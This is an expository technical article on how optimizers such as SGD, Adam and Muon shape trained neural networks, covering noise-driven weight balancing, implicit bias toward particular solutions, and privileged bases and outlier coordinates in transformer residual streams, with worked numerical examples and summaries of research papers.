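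Only the square of g appears, so its sign doesn't matter. Suppose the input is always 1 and the label is 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half. With a squared-error loss the best product is 1, and g = 2(uw − y), where y is the label. The weights u = 2 and w = 0.5 are already at the minimum, and there u² − w² is 3.75. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step has two possible results:

| Label | g | New u | New w | New uw | New u² − w² |
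|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1 | 2.05 | 0.70 | 1.435 | 3.7125 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 1.95 | 0.30 | 0.585 | 3.7125 |

The two labels move the product in opposite directions, and later steps correct the error. But a step with either label shrinks the difference u² − w² by 1 percent, and no later step reverses that. After 500 steps with g² at 1, about 0.7 percent of the difference remains (0.99^500). The real run is somewhat faster because the product fluctuates around 1, which makes g² larger on average. The weights end up near u = w = 1, although the loss is the same there as at the starting point.

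With full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, the two labels average to 1, so g is zero at the starting point and the weights stay there. Gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, conserves u² − w² from any starting point. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance but cuts the shrinkage of u² − w² per step to a quarter, so the total shrinkage halves, and it disappears as the step size approaches zero.

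Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended this result to any loss with a rescaling symmetry. For two single weights, u² − w² decays at a rate equal to the variance of g times η/S, where S is the number of examples in a minibatch. They also simulated a third kind of training, full-batch gradient descent with independent Gaussian noise added to each weight. Unlike ordinary SGD, this training behaves like genetic drift. In the simulation, u² − w² grew without limit because the weights wandered along the valley of equally good solutions.

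Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, explain why the weights move toward the balanced point. To a first approximation, SGD minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. In the two-weight network, that squared length is g²(u² + w²). When g² = 1, it is 4.25 at the starting point and 2 at u = w = 1, the lowest value on that side of the valley. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives a similar rule for other symmetries, in which the steady motion is toward smaller total gradient noise.

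### Conservation laws that real training breaks

Kunin and colleagues worked out what gradient flow conserves under each type of symmetry: the sum of the weights concerned for translation, their squared length for scale, and the difference between the squared lengths of the incoming and outgoing weights for rescaling. They then calculated how ordinary training breaks each of these conservation laws.

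In the scale case, the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so by Pythagoras every step adds η²|g|² to the vector's squared length, where g is now the whole gradient for those weights. Weight decay shortens the vector again. Once the two effects balance, the vector keeps turning by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. With the common settings η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that is about a quarter of a degree per step, whatever the data. Continued movement is therefore poor evidence that a network is still learning.

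They compared their formulas with the training of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on a dataset of small photographs, and the predicted curves almost exactly matched the measured ones. The prediction for the weights just before the final softmax requires no data. Their sum decays exponentially from its initial value at a rate that depends only on the weight decay. This is a very clear case of incidental structure, though a dull one. The formulas for scale and rescaling are less of a forecast, since they use gradient sizes measured during the run.

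How much this matters depends on the learning rate η and the length of the run. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) derives conservation laws for transformers and shows that the error in these laws under SGD grows with η² times the number of steps. It also finds that the laws hold approximately in practice. In the two-weight example, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 increases the 500 steps to about five million. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, also breaks the rescaling laws, most strongly when the learning rate is close to the largest value at which training stays stable.

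### Noise that decides what a layer represents

Equal weights are a special case. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, for a broad family of symmetries, SGD settles at a single point along the symmetry direction, wherever it started. At that point the gradient noise on the two sides is equal, but the weights may not be, whereas weight decay always pulls toward equal sizes. For a scale symmetry without weight decay, the settling point is at infinity, which fits the Pythagoras argument.

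A small nonlinear network was trained to reproduce a list of 40 numbers, using labels in which one number was five times as noisy as the others. After 10,000 steps of SGD, its internal representation matched the noise calculation's prediction. Full-batch gradient descent produced a completely different one.

Arditi and colleagues trained a two-layer network to output its input unchanged. Each layer added its result to its input, so setting every weight to zero solves the task perfectly, with no learned structure. The labels contained random noise, and SGD consistently ended far from zero. When the noise was equal in all coordinates, the first layer learned an arbitrary rotation and the second layer undid it. When the noise was unequal, the first layer also stretched each coordinate by the fourth root of its noise variance, and the second shrank it back. A coordinate with 16 times the noise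 variance of another was stretched twice as much.

The first layer's amplification of certain coordinates does nothing for the output, though someone who examined only that layer might look for a reason for it. Weight decay reduced the amplification but, according to the theory, cannot remove it at any finite strength. Yet when Arditi and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, which leaves the network able to compute the same functions, the weights collapsed to zero without any weight decay. So the structure depends on how the programmer writes the layer as well as on the noise. These are small networks trained with plain SGD at a constant learning rate, and the predictions were less accurate for some combinations of input and label noise. Whether the same calculation works for Adam is an open question.

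Strong noise can also remove structure. If u and w are both zero in the two-weight network, both slopes are zero and the weights stay at zero. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) showed that noise can pull weights into such traps even when the average gradient points out of them. Near a trap, each step multiplies the distance from it by a random factor. If the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, the distance shrinks in a typical run, because one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, even though the average factor is 1.05.

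Ziyin found that, in a problem with a rotation symmetry, SGD with a large learning rate produced low-rank weight matrices, which respond to fewer independent directions in their input than they could. This happened without weight decay, and the low-rank solutions disappeared when he removed the symmetry from the model. A low-rank matrix is therefore weak evidence that the task is simple. Milder noise has less influence on what a network learns. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), which assumes the weights are already balanced, finds that noise changes how long each stage of learning takes but not the order of the stages.

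### Representational drift

Networks do undergo something closer to a random walk, but later in training. Neuroscientists use the term representational drift when brain cells gradually change how they respond to something while behaviour stays the same. In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, the response to an odour changes over days although the animal still recognises it. The response changes more slowly when the odour is familiar.

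Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, reproduced both effects with no noise except the random order of the training examples. They trained a linear network with two layers of weights to reproduce its input. Weight decay fixed the sizes of the weights, so the best solutions differed only by a rotation of the hidden representation. Each example pushed the weights slightly off the set of best solutions, and later examples brought them back to a slightly different place in it. Over a long time, the representation wandered through the possible rotations.

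The wandering is random because rotating a solution doesn't change the size of the gradients. Every rotated solution is equally noisy, so the network has no less noisy solution to move toward. The rate is proportional to the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate slows the wandering eightfold. For a large network, the formula implies that the representation of an input that makes up half the training examples wanders a little under half as fast as those of other inputs.

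Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found the same kind of wandering under several learning rules, some meant to resemble those in the brain. The wandering sped up as the inputs the network had learned to ignore became more varied. In his account, the random walk occurs only in a late phase, after any steady movement along the set of solutions has finished. In a network like that of Arditi and colleagues, SGD with noisy labels would therefore settle the stretching first and then keep changing the rotation.

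In all of these models, the hidden layer is free to rotate. A ReLU between the two layers prevents this because it acts on each coordinate separately. Adam also singles out particular coordinates, because it treats each weight separately. These results don't show how much representations drift in a large language model.

### A test for neutral drift, weight by weight

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, looked for neutral drift directly. They trained a network with 83 weights and biases to sort iris flowers into three species from four measurements. Copies whose starting weights differed by at most one part in a hundred million moved steadily apart during training, although their losses stayed the same. They also set a trained network's weights to zero one at a time and found that many of them hardly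 mattered. One explanation for the divergence was that these unimportant weights were wandering at random.

Someone who takes 10,000 one-metre steps, each forward or backward at random, walks 10 kilometres but typically ends only about 100 metres from the start. To test whether weights drift in this way, Danovski and colleagues compared the total distance each weight travelled with its net displacement relative to its initial size. Random drift should leave some weights with a long path and a small displacement, but they found none. Displacement rose in proportion to distance, and they judged simple neutral drift an unlikely explanation. They thought it more plausible that larger outputs kept lowering the loss even after the network had classified the flowers correctly, so the weights kept moving outward.

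We can conclude little about ordinary training from this result, because the experiment used full-batch gradient descent with a small learning rate. Without minibatch noise, the weights had no source of random drift. Repeating the test with minibatches, late in training, would be more informative.

Even then, a direct path would not show that selection pressure had moved the weight. In the two-weight example, u² − w² goes straight to zero while the loss at the minimum stays the same. A researcher who used a random walk as the null model would wrongly classify that movement as adaptive. The test can also miss real wandering, because a slow rotation spreads its movement over many weights at once.

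### Learning rate and batch size against population size

The controls on the two kinds of noise do look alike. In one generation, sampling changes the frequency p of an allele by a random amount with variance p(1 − p)/(2N_e). In one SGD step, minibatch noise changes a weight by a random amount with variance

$$\frac{\eta^2 C}{S}$$

where C is the variance of that weight's gradient from one example to the next. Doubling the effective population size halves the variance in a population, and doubling the batch size halves it in SGD. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) argues that for a given amount of data only the ratio η/S matters, so doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves training much the same until the steps become too large.

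The resemblance ends with the direction of the noise. The sampling variance of an allele depends on how common it is and not on what it does. C differs from weight to weight, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes the noise as strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest. SGD therefore shakes a network most where its function is most sensitive, and not at all along a symmetry direction. The noise that Grimmer adds to make SGD simulate evolution has a variance of

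$$W = \mu^2 I - (V_{\text{next}} - V)$$

where μ is the typical size of a mutation, I is the identity matrix, and V and V_next are the variances of the simulated population in this generation and the next. If that variance stays constant, the noise is equally strong in every direction, symmetry directions included. This is the same sort of noise that made u² − w² grow without limit.

Minibatch noise can also vanish. If every label in the two-weight example were 1, g would be zero everywhere on the curve uw = 1, and the weights would stop wherever they reached it. Genetic drift, by contrast, continues in any finite population until one allele is fixed. Ziyin, Li and colleagues doubt that vanishing noise matters for language models, which have far too much training text to fit perfectly.

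Evolution has some noise of the SGD kind as well. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, modelled a population in which each individual encounters a random microenvironment in every generation, much as each SGD step uses a random minibatch. If a genotype's fitness has average f and variance V across the microenvironments, the effective population size falls to roughly

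$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + V/f^2}$$

where N is the number of individuals. In addition to this stronger drift, there is a steady push toward genotypes that do about equally well everywhere, even if their average fitness is slightly lower. In simulations with 128 individuals the population contained noticeably more of these generalists than it did when everyone shared the average environment. The evidence comes from a model with very short genomes, and the effect is strongest in populations of around that size.

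SGD also has a rough counterpart to the drift barrier. Ziyin, Li and colleagues considered a loss that is almost symmetric, with a weak preference for one point along the symmetry direction. If the preference is strong compared with the noise, SGD settles close to the preferred point, at a distance proportional to η/S. If it is weak, SGD settles near the point where the noise balances and does not gain the preferred point's small advantage. The comparison is imperfect because the weights move to a definite place, whereas the fate of an allele below the drift barrier is almost random. A better biological comparison is Lynch's argument that where selection is too weak to control genome size, the balance between mutations that add and remove DNA determines whether the genome grows or shrinks.

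## How does the optimizer decide which solution is found?

Solutions joined by a symmetry direction all compute the same function, but a network can also have many solutions that fit the training data equally well and compute different functions. The loss does not determine which of these solutions the network reaches, so something else in the training procedure must determine it. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these solutions rather than others.

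### Why equally good solutions exist

Each training example imposes one equation on the weights of a linear model. With three weights and two examples, a line of weight settings satisfies both equations. In general, with d weights and n consistent examples, the set of solutions has at least d − n dimensions. A linear model with a million weights and 10,000 examples therefore has at least 990,000 independent directions in which its weights can move without changing the loss.

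This count is only a rough guide for large networks, because they aren't linear. Language models cannot fit all their training text, so the practical question for them is which solution the optimizer finds among those with the same nonzero loss.

### One training example, two answers

Take a model with two weights and a single training example, the input x = (2, 1) with target 5. This is the earlier two-weight network with its inputs swapped. The loss is

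$$L = (2w_1 + w_2 - 5)^2$$

and every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 brings it to zero, including (0, 5) and (100, −195). The gradient is

$$2\,(2w_1 + w_2 - 5)\,(2,\; 1)$$

which is always a multiple of (2, 1). Gradient descent from zero weights can therefore only reach points of the form (2c, c), and the only one of these that solves the problem is (2, 1).

Now suppose the optimizer uses only the sign of each slope, as an idealised Adam would. Both slopes are negative until the model fits the example, so the weights stay equal and end at (5/3, 5/3), as they did under Adam in the earlier version.

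Both models output 5 on the training input, but on the input (0, 1) gradient descent's model outputs 1 and the sign method's model outputs 5/3. The training data contain no evidence about which is better.

Each method finds the solution that is smallest by a different measure. Gradient descent's weights, (2, 1), have a Euclidean length of 2.24, the shortest of any solution, compared with 2.36 for the sign method's weights, (5/3, 5/3). The sign method instead makes the larger of the two weights as small as possible, 1.67 compared with 2 for gradient descent. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves the sign-method result for any single training input, when the weights start at zero and the step sizes shrink toward zero but add up to infinity.

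The solution depends on where gradient descent starts. From (1, 0) instead of zero, it ends at (2.2, 0.6), because it can only add multiples of (2, 1) to its starting point. Training doesn't change any part of the starting weights perpendicular to (2, 1).

### Classification and the margin

Classification differs because the weights never settle. Suppose the labels y are +1 and −1, the model predicts the sign of w·x, and the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w classifies every example correctly. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), is above zero for any finite weights, and scaling up the weights of a correct classifier always reduces it. The weights can therefore grow without limit during training, but only their direction affects the predictions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (the 2022 survey) notes that when the inputs have more coordinates than there are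 examples, infinitely many directions classify all the training data correctly, and only some of them do well on new data.

The directions differ in their margin, which is the score of the worst-placed example divided by the size of the weights:

$$\text{margin}(w) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)}{\|w\|}$$

When size is measured by Euclidean length, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. The result holds for any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small constant learning rate, as long as the loss has an exponential tail like the one above.

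The result follows from the tail, where an example with a score of 10 contributes about 150 times less to the gradient than one with a score of 5. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary come to supply almost all of the gradient and so determine its direction. Unlike in the regression example, the starting point eventually stops mattering, because the weights grow so large that it is negligible in comparison. But convergence is slow: for almost all datasets, the distance from the final direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million.

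In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) showed that Adam maximizes a different margin from gradient descent, one measured with the max-norm, which is the size of the largest weight. If the only training example is (2, 1) with label +1, gradient descent's weights approach the direction (2, 1) and Adam's approach (1, 1). Gradient descent's classifier then labels the input (−1, 1.5) as −1, while Adam's labels it +1.

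The proof assumes separable data, a decaying learning rate, a nonzero starting gradient for every weight, the full dataset at every step, and a value of zero for Adam's small constant ε. Earlier work had shown that with a positive ε, Adam eventually reaches the same Euclidean margin as gradient descent, because the gradients shrink until ε dominates the denominator and the division no longer rescales the weights relative to each other.

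Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, showed that both results can describe one training run at different times. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, Adam's steps begin to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε)². For the default ε of 10⁻⁸, log(1/ε)² is about 340. At that point the classifier still nearly maximizes the max-norm margin. Getting close to the best Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, and 1/ε is 100 million. A theorem about the limit of infinite training can therefore be correct and still describe a stage that no practical run reaches.

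Using less than the full dataset at each step also changes which solution Adam finds. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) trained on one example at a time with ε set to zero. They constructed datasets in which all the coordinates of an example have the same absolute value, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). Every coordinate then has the same typical gradient size, so dividing by it doesn't change the relative sizes of the steps, and the classifier approaches the largest Euclidean margin. On other datasets, the solution depends on the data. SGD favours the largest Euclidean margin at any batch size.

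### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that several developers have used to train very large language models. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same directions but singular values of 1. For example, suppose the gradient is

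$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2. Apart from the learning rate and the minus sign, the three methods take these steps:

| Method | Step | Stretch along (1, 1) | Stretch along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Sign method | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
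| Muon | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Muon gives the weaker direction as much of the step as the stronger one, while the sign method drops it completely.

For Muon, the corresponding measure of size is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that an idealized Muon without momentum and with a decaying learning rate maximizes the spectral-norm margin on separable data with several classes. In the regression example with two weights, the weight matrix has a single row and therefore only one singular value, so Muon moves along (2, 1) and reaches the same solution as gradient descent.

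However, Muon in practice only approximates this step. It divides the gradient by its overall size plus a constant of about 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values toward 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that on linearly separable data with two classes and a small enough constant learning rate, this version eventually maximizes the same Euclidean margin as gradient descent. The reason is similar to the one for Adam. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the polynomial's inputs are so small that it is almost linear, and the step becomes proportional to the gradient.

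Removing the constant doesn't restore the spectral-norm result. Wu and colleagues consider a single training example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent reaches weights whose diagonal entries have a ratio of 2, and exact Muon reaches a ratio of 1. Applying a simpler cubic polynomial once gives a ratio of 11/7, which maximizes neither margin. The spectral-norm result returns if the number of polynomial steps increases slowly during training. The theorem describes only the limit, so practical Muon, like Adam, may still behave like its idealised version for most of an ordinary run.

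### Equal error in larger networks

These theorems cover linear models, so experiments are needed to test whether the optimizer also matters in larger networks. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the next-day volatility of large American companies' shares. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon and tuned each combination separately. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in average test error.

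They then gave the three optimizers identical starting weights and identical batches in the same order. In 11 of the 12 comparisons between optimizers on the same architecture, the predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of a single optimizer. The exception was the transformer, where Adam's and Muon's predictions were no further apart than those of repeated runs. Predictions differed by 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7 percent of it. One type of recurrent network relied mostly on recent days when trained with Adam, but gave considerable weight to a band of earlier days when trained with Muon.

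Share prices are so noisy that quite different functions can predict them with equal error, so which one is found depends a lot on the optimizer. A simple linear formula from econometrics had a lower error than any of the networks. Functions with equal error may be more alike in a task where the data contain more information, such as predicting text.

In language and vision, different optimizers often reach different losses, which makes them harder to compare fairly. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared models trained with Muon and Adam on the same training budget. The Muon models performed better on average on corrupted images and misspelled text, and adapted better to new tasks. Their hidden vectors also had a higher effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the vectors use. In a language model with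 124 million weights, the effective rank averaged over layers was 16.0 for Muon and 11.1 for Adam.

Muon also trains faster, so some of these differences may exist because its models were further along in training. Ruan and colleagues proved that Muon has the advantage over Adam even at equal loss, but only for a one-layer linear model trained on data with a particular structure.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, offer a way to separate the two explanations by comparing runs when each reaches the same training loss. In small synthetic tasks, this comparison removed most of the learning rate's effect, so the learning rate had mainly changed how far training had progressed. The comparison did not remove the effect of an exponent that controls how strongly Adam rescales each weight's update.

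### Optimizers as a design choice

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should choose optimizers partly for the solutions they produce, not only for their speed. An architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but training may be able to reach only some of them. For example, a recurrent network may be able to represent a function that gradient descent cannot find, because the gradients vanish before training reaches it.

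Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam) and Shampoo, an optimizer that, like Muon, takes account of the matrix structure of the weights. From identical starting weights, the network trained with Shampoo kept more of its accuracy on the earlier tasks than the other two, and its hidden representation had a lower effective rank. Pascanu and colleagues think a compact representation leaves more room for later tasks. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon produced a higher effective rank, which they consider an advantage for learning new tasks. The networks and tasks were very different, so both results may be right, but the type of optimizer alone is not a reliable guide to a network's effective rank.

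One objection is that researchers could get the same effect by changing how the model writes its weights. Pascanu and colleagues accept this, and the two-weight example shows why. Suppose each weight is written as a square, w = v², and the same optimizer, gradient descent with tiny steps, trains v instead of w on the same training example. The model can still represent any solution with positive weights. But each weight now changes in proportion to its own size as well as the slope of the loss, so the weight with the larger input gets further ahead than before. If both values of v start at 0.1, training ends near w = (2.42, 0.16), and the answer on the input (0, 1) is 0.16 instead of 1.

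A programmer could instead leave the weights as they are and multiply each weight's gradient step by the weight's size. With tiny steps, this produces the same path. Pascanu and colleagues describe a method of this kind for producing sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. They think changing the optimizer is more practical when fine-tuning a large model whose architecture is already fixed. Someone who picked an optimizer for this purpose would be choosing sparsity deliberately, even though nothing in the loss would reward it.

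### Changing optimizers partway

Qu and colleagues studied the effect of changing the optimizer between pretraining and fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a narrower purpose. They pretrained two language models with 561 million weights, one with Muon and one with Adam, and roughly matched their performance on a set of benchmarks. They then fine-tuned each model with each optimizer on Wikipedia text. The table gives the perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of the perplexity before. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

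| Pretrained with | Fine-tuned with Muon | Fine-tuned with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Adam | 0.719 | 0.710 |

Each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer that had pretrained it, so the results can't be explained simply by one optimizer being better at fine-tuning. The differences were small, but a larger one appeared when Llama 2-7B, which its developers had pretrained with Adam, was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Adam reached 61.7 percent accuracy and Muon 57.4 percent. That experiment had no Muon-pretrained model for comparison, so it can't show whether Muon did worse because the model was pretrained with a different optimizer or because Muon is generally weaker on this task.

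Qu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the two optimizers' implicit biases. The Muon-trained weight matrices spread their strength over more directions. The best learning rate was also lower after switching optimizers, as if larger steps damaged what the model had learned. They reasoned that restricting the steps should help, and tested this with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small addition to them. LoRA shrank the gap by 39 percent for the Muon-pretrained model and by 78 percent for the Adam-pretrained one. On the mathematics problems the gap nearly vanished, but partly because LoRA lowered Adam's accuracy to 59.6 percent. The evidence fits their explanation but doesn't show that the biases they proved for a linear model cause the mismatch.

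### How long the starting weights matter

In the two-weight regression, gradient descent never removes the part of the starting weights that the gradient cannot reach. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens in networks that classify small photographs. They multiplied the random starting weights of a nine-layer network by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained it with each optimizer at the same low learning rate.

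With SGD and batches of 128 images, the network fitted more than 99.5 percent of the training images at every scale of starting weights. But its accuracy on new images ranged from 85 percent with the smallest starting weights to about 59 percent with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged. With Adam and Muon, the gap was only about four percentage points.

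SGD does not always preserve the influence of its starting point. A well-tuned SGD recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images removed the gap and reached 94.2 percent accuracy. In the two-weight example, weight decay also removes this influence, because it shrinks the leftover part of the starting weights and no gradient opposes it. Das and colleagues found that under SGD without weight decay, the influence of the starting weights fades with the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size, not with the number of epochs. Their experiments varied only the scale of the starting weights, so they do not show whether other features of the starting point, such as which neuron takes on which role, also disappear.

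### Different functions and different insides

The choice between (2, 1) and (5/3, 5/3) changes what a model outputs. Other effects of training, such as the balance that minibatch noise produces between two multiplied weights, change the model's weights but not its outputs. To find out whether an optimizer changed the function, a researcher has to compare outputs on new inputs, as Cortesi and colleagues did. Comparing hidden layers can mislead. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in linear networks with several layers, either the hidden representation or the function can change while the other stays the same. How well one network's hidden layer predicted another's depended more on whether each representation was specific to its task than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

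*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two representations preserve the same information about the input, they can support any task equally well. This is compatible with the result for linear networks, because later layers may still use that information differently. The converse fails, because two models can give the same answers while keeping different information that the task doesn't need. Effective rank and the outlier coordinates that some researchers attribute to Adam are also internal properties, and a difference in either doesn't by itself show that two networks compute different functions.

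But a purely internal difference can affect the function once training resumes. In the earlier network with the output u·w·x, the weights u = 2, w = 0.5 and the balanced weights u = w = 1 compute the same function, because uw = 1 in both. One SGD step on the label 0.5 reduces uw to 0.585 from the first set of weights, but only to 0.81 from the balanced set.

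## Why do transformers single out individual coordinates?

The solution that the Adam optimizer finds depends on the coordinates in which the programmer wrote the weights. In a transformer, this dependence seems to affect the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of this vector hold values up to 20 times larger than any of the others. A representation has a privileged basis when its individual coordinates behave differently from random directions. The residual stream of a trained transformer has one, although the architecture gives almost no reason to expect it.

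### Rotating the residual stream

A layer reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix. Suppose we rotate the residual vector x with a rotation matrix R. If we also replace each reading matrix W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation, then

$$(W R^{\top})(R x) = W x$$

and the layer receives exactly the numbers it received before. Multiplying each writing matrix by R puts the layer's output into the rotated coordinates, where the next layer expects it. After the same change to the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, the rotated transformer computes the same function as the original.

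With two coordinates, the residual vector might be (3, 4) and a layer's reading weights (2, 1), which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Rotating both can turn the vector into (5, 0) and the weights into (2, −1), and the result is still 10, even though the vector now lies entirely in the first coordinate. Neuron activations can't be freely rotated in this way, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

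The argument extends to training if the random starting weights are equally likely to have any orientation and the optimizer works the same way in every orientation. Gradient descent meets the second condition, because rotating the weights rotates the gradient in the same way, so a rotated network takes rotated steps. Every orientation of the finished residual stream should then be equally likely. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a large feature's component along each coordinate should typically be about 1/36 of the feature's length (one over the square root of 1,280).

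Engineers use the rotation argument when they quantize models, storing each number with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those have to reach from −80 to 80 to include outliers, they lie more than 10 apart, and ordinary values near 1 lose nearly all their detail. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated trained models to remove the outliers from the residual stream without changing the output. Its 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights kept 99 percent of the original model's performance on tests without worked examples.

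### Kurtosis as a test

To detect a privileged basis without choosing a cut-off for what counts as large, researchers use kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d coordinates of one vector, with mean μ, it is

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2\right)^2}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. (Some researchers subtract the 3 and report excess kurtosis.) If 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a typical size of 1 and one more coordinate has the value 20, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 74. As a single coordinate comes to dominate completely, the kurtosis approaches d, the number of coordinates, so wider models can reach higher values.

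Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explained why a stream without special coordinates should have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually generated by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and then rescaling the vector. If every feature points in a random direction, the residual vector is a sum of such vectors, and sums of normal variables are normal. They found a kurtosis far above 3 in a trained transformer, and almost exactly 3 after applying one fixed random rotation to the same vectors.

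That rotated copy is an unusually good null model because it holds the same information as the original, from the same weights and the same text, and differs only in its coordinates. A kurtosis above 3 shows that some coordinates are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that none are, since normally distributed features would also produce it.

### Ruling out causes

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a language model with 200 million weights. They counted any value with a magnitude above 6 as an outlier, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced at least one. They then looked for anything that could make one coordinate different from another.

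One candidate explanation was LayerNorm, the normalization step in many transformers. It subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one and multiplies each by its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that subtracts nothing and uses a single scale for the whole vector. The model performed just as well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

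Rounding was another possible explanation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small one's digits. A network might therefore do better if it kept large features in their own coordinates. Elhage and colleagues first rotated a trained model and ran it again. The loss, about 3.02, rose by much less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

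They then trained two more models with rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, the same fixed random rotation was placed between the residual stream and every layer, so all the layers worked in one set of coordinates and communicated through another. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write had its own random rotation, so no two layers worked in the same coordinates. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that special coordinates protect against rounding errors.

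| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Tails in the layers' own coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | far above 3 | the same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as heavy as in the original |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slight, mostly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model, the outliers appeared in the coordinates of the layers' weights, not in those of the stream that connects the layers. The outliers almost vanished when the layers had no coordinates in common. So a transformer of this size can reach its usual loss without the outliers, and a single layer produces only a small effect.

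Adam also works in the coordinates of the weights, and it was the strongest remaining candidate, so Elhage and colleagues provisionally thought it the likely cause. They had not trained a model without Adam, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might be involved.

### Adam against SGD

The sign method, a stand-in for an idealised Adam, shows how the dependence arises. Ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign, its step on the gradient (3, 4) is (1, 1). The rotation from the earlier example turns this gradient into (5, 0), for which the step is (1, 0). But rotating the original step gives (1.4, −0.2), so the two networks, which computed the same function before the step, compute different functions after it. Gradient descent does not have this problem because its step is the gradient itself, so the step rotates with the gradient.

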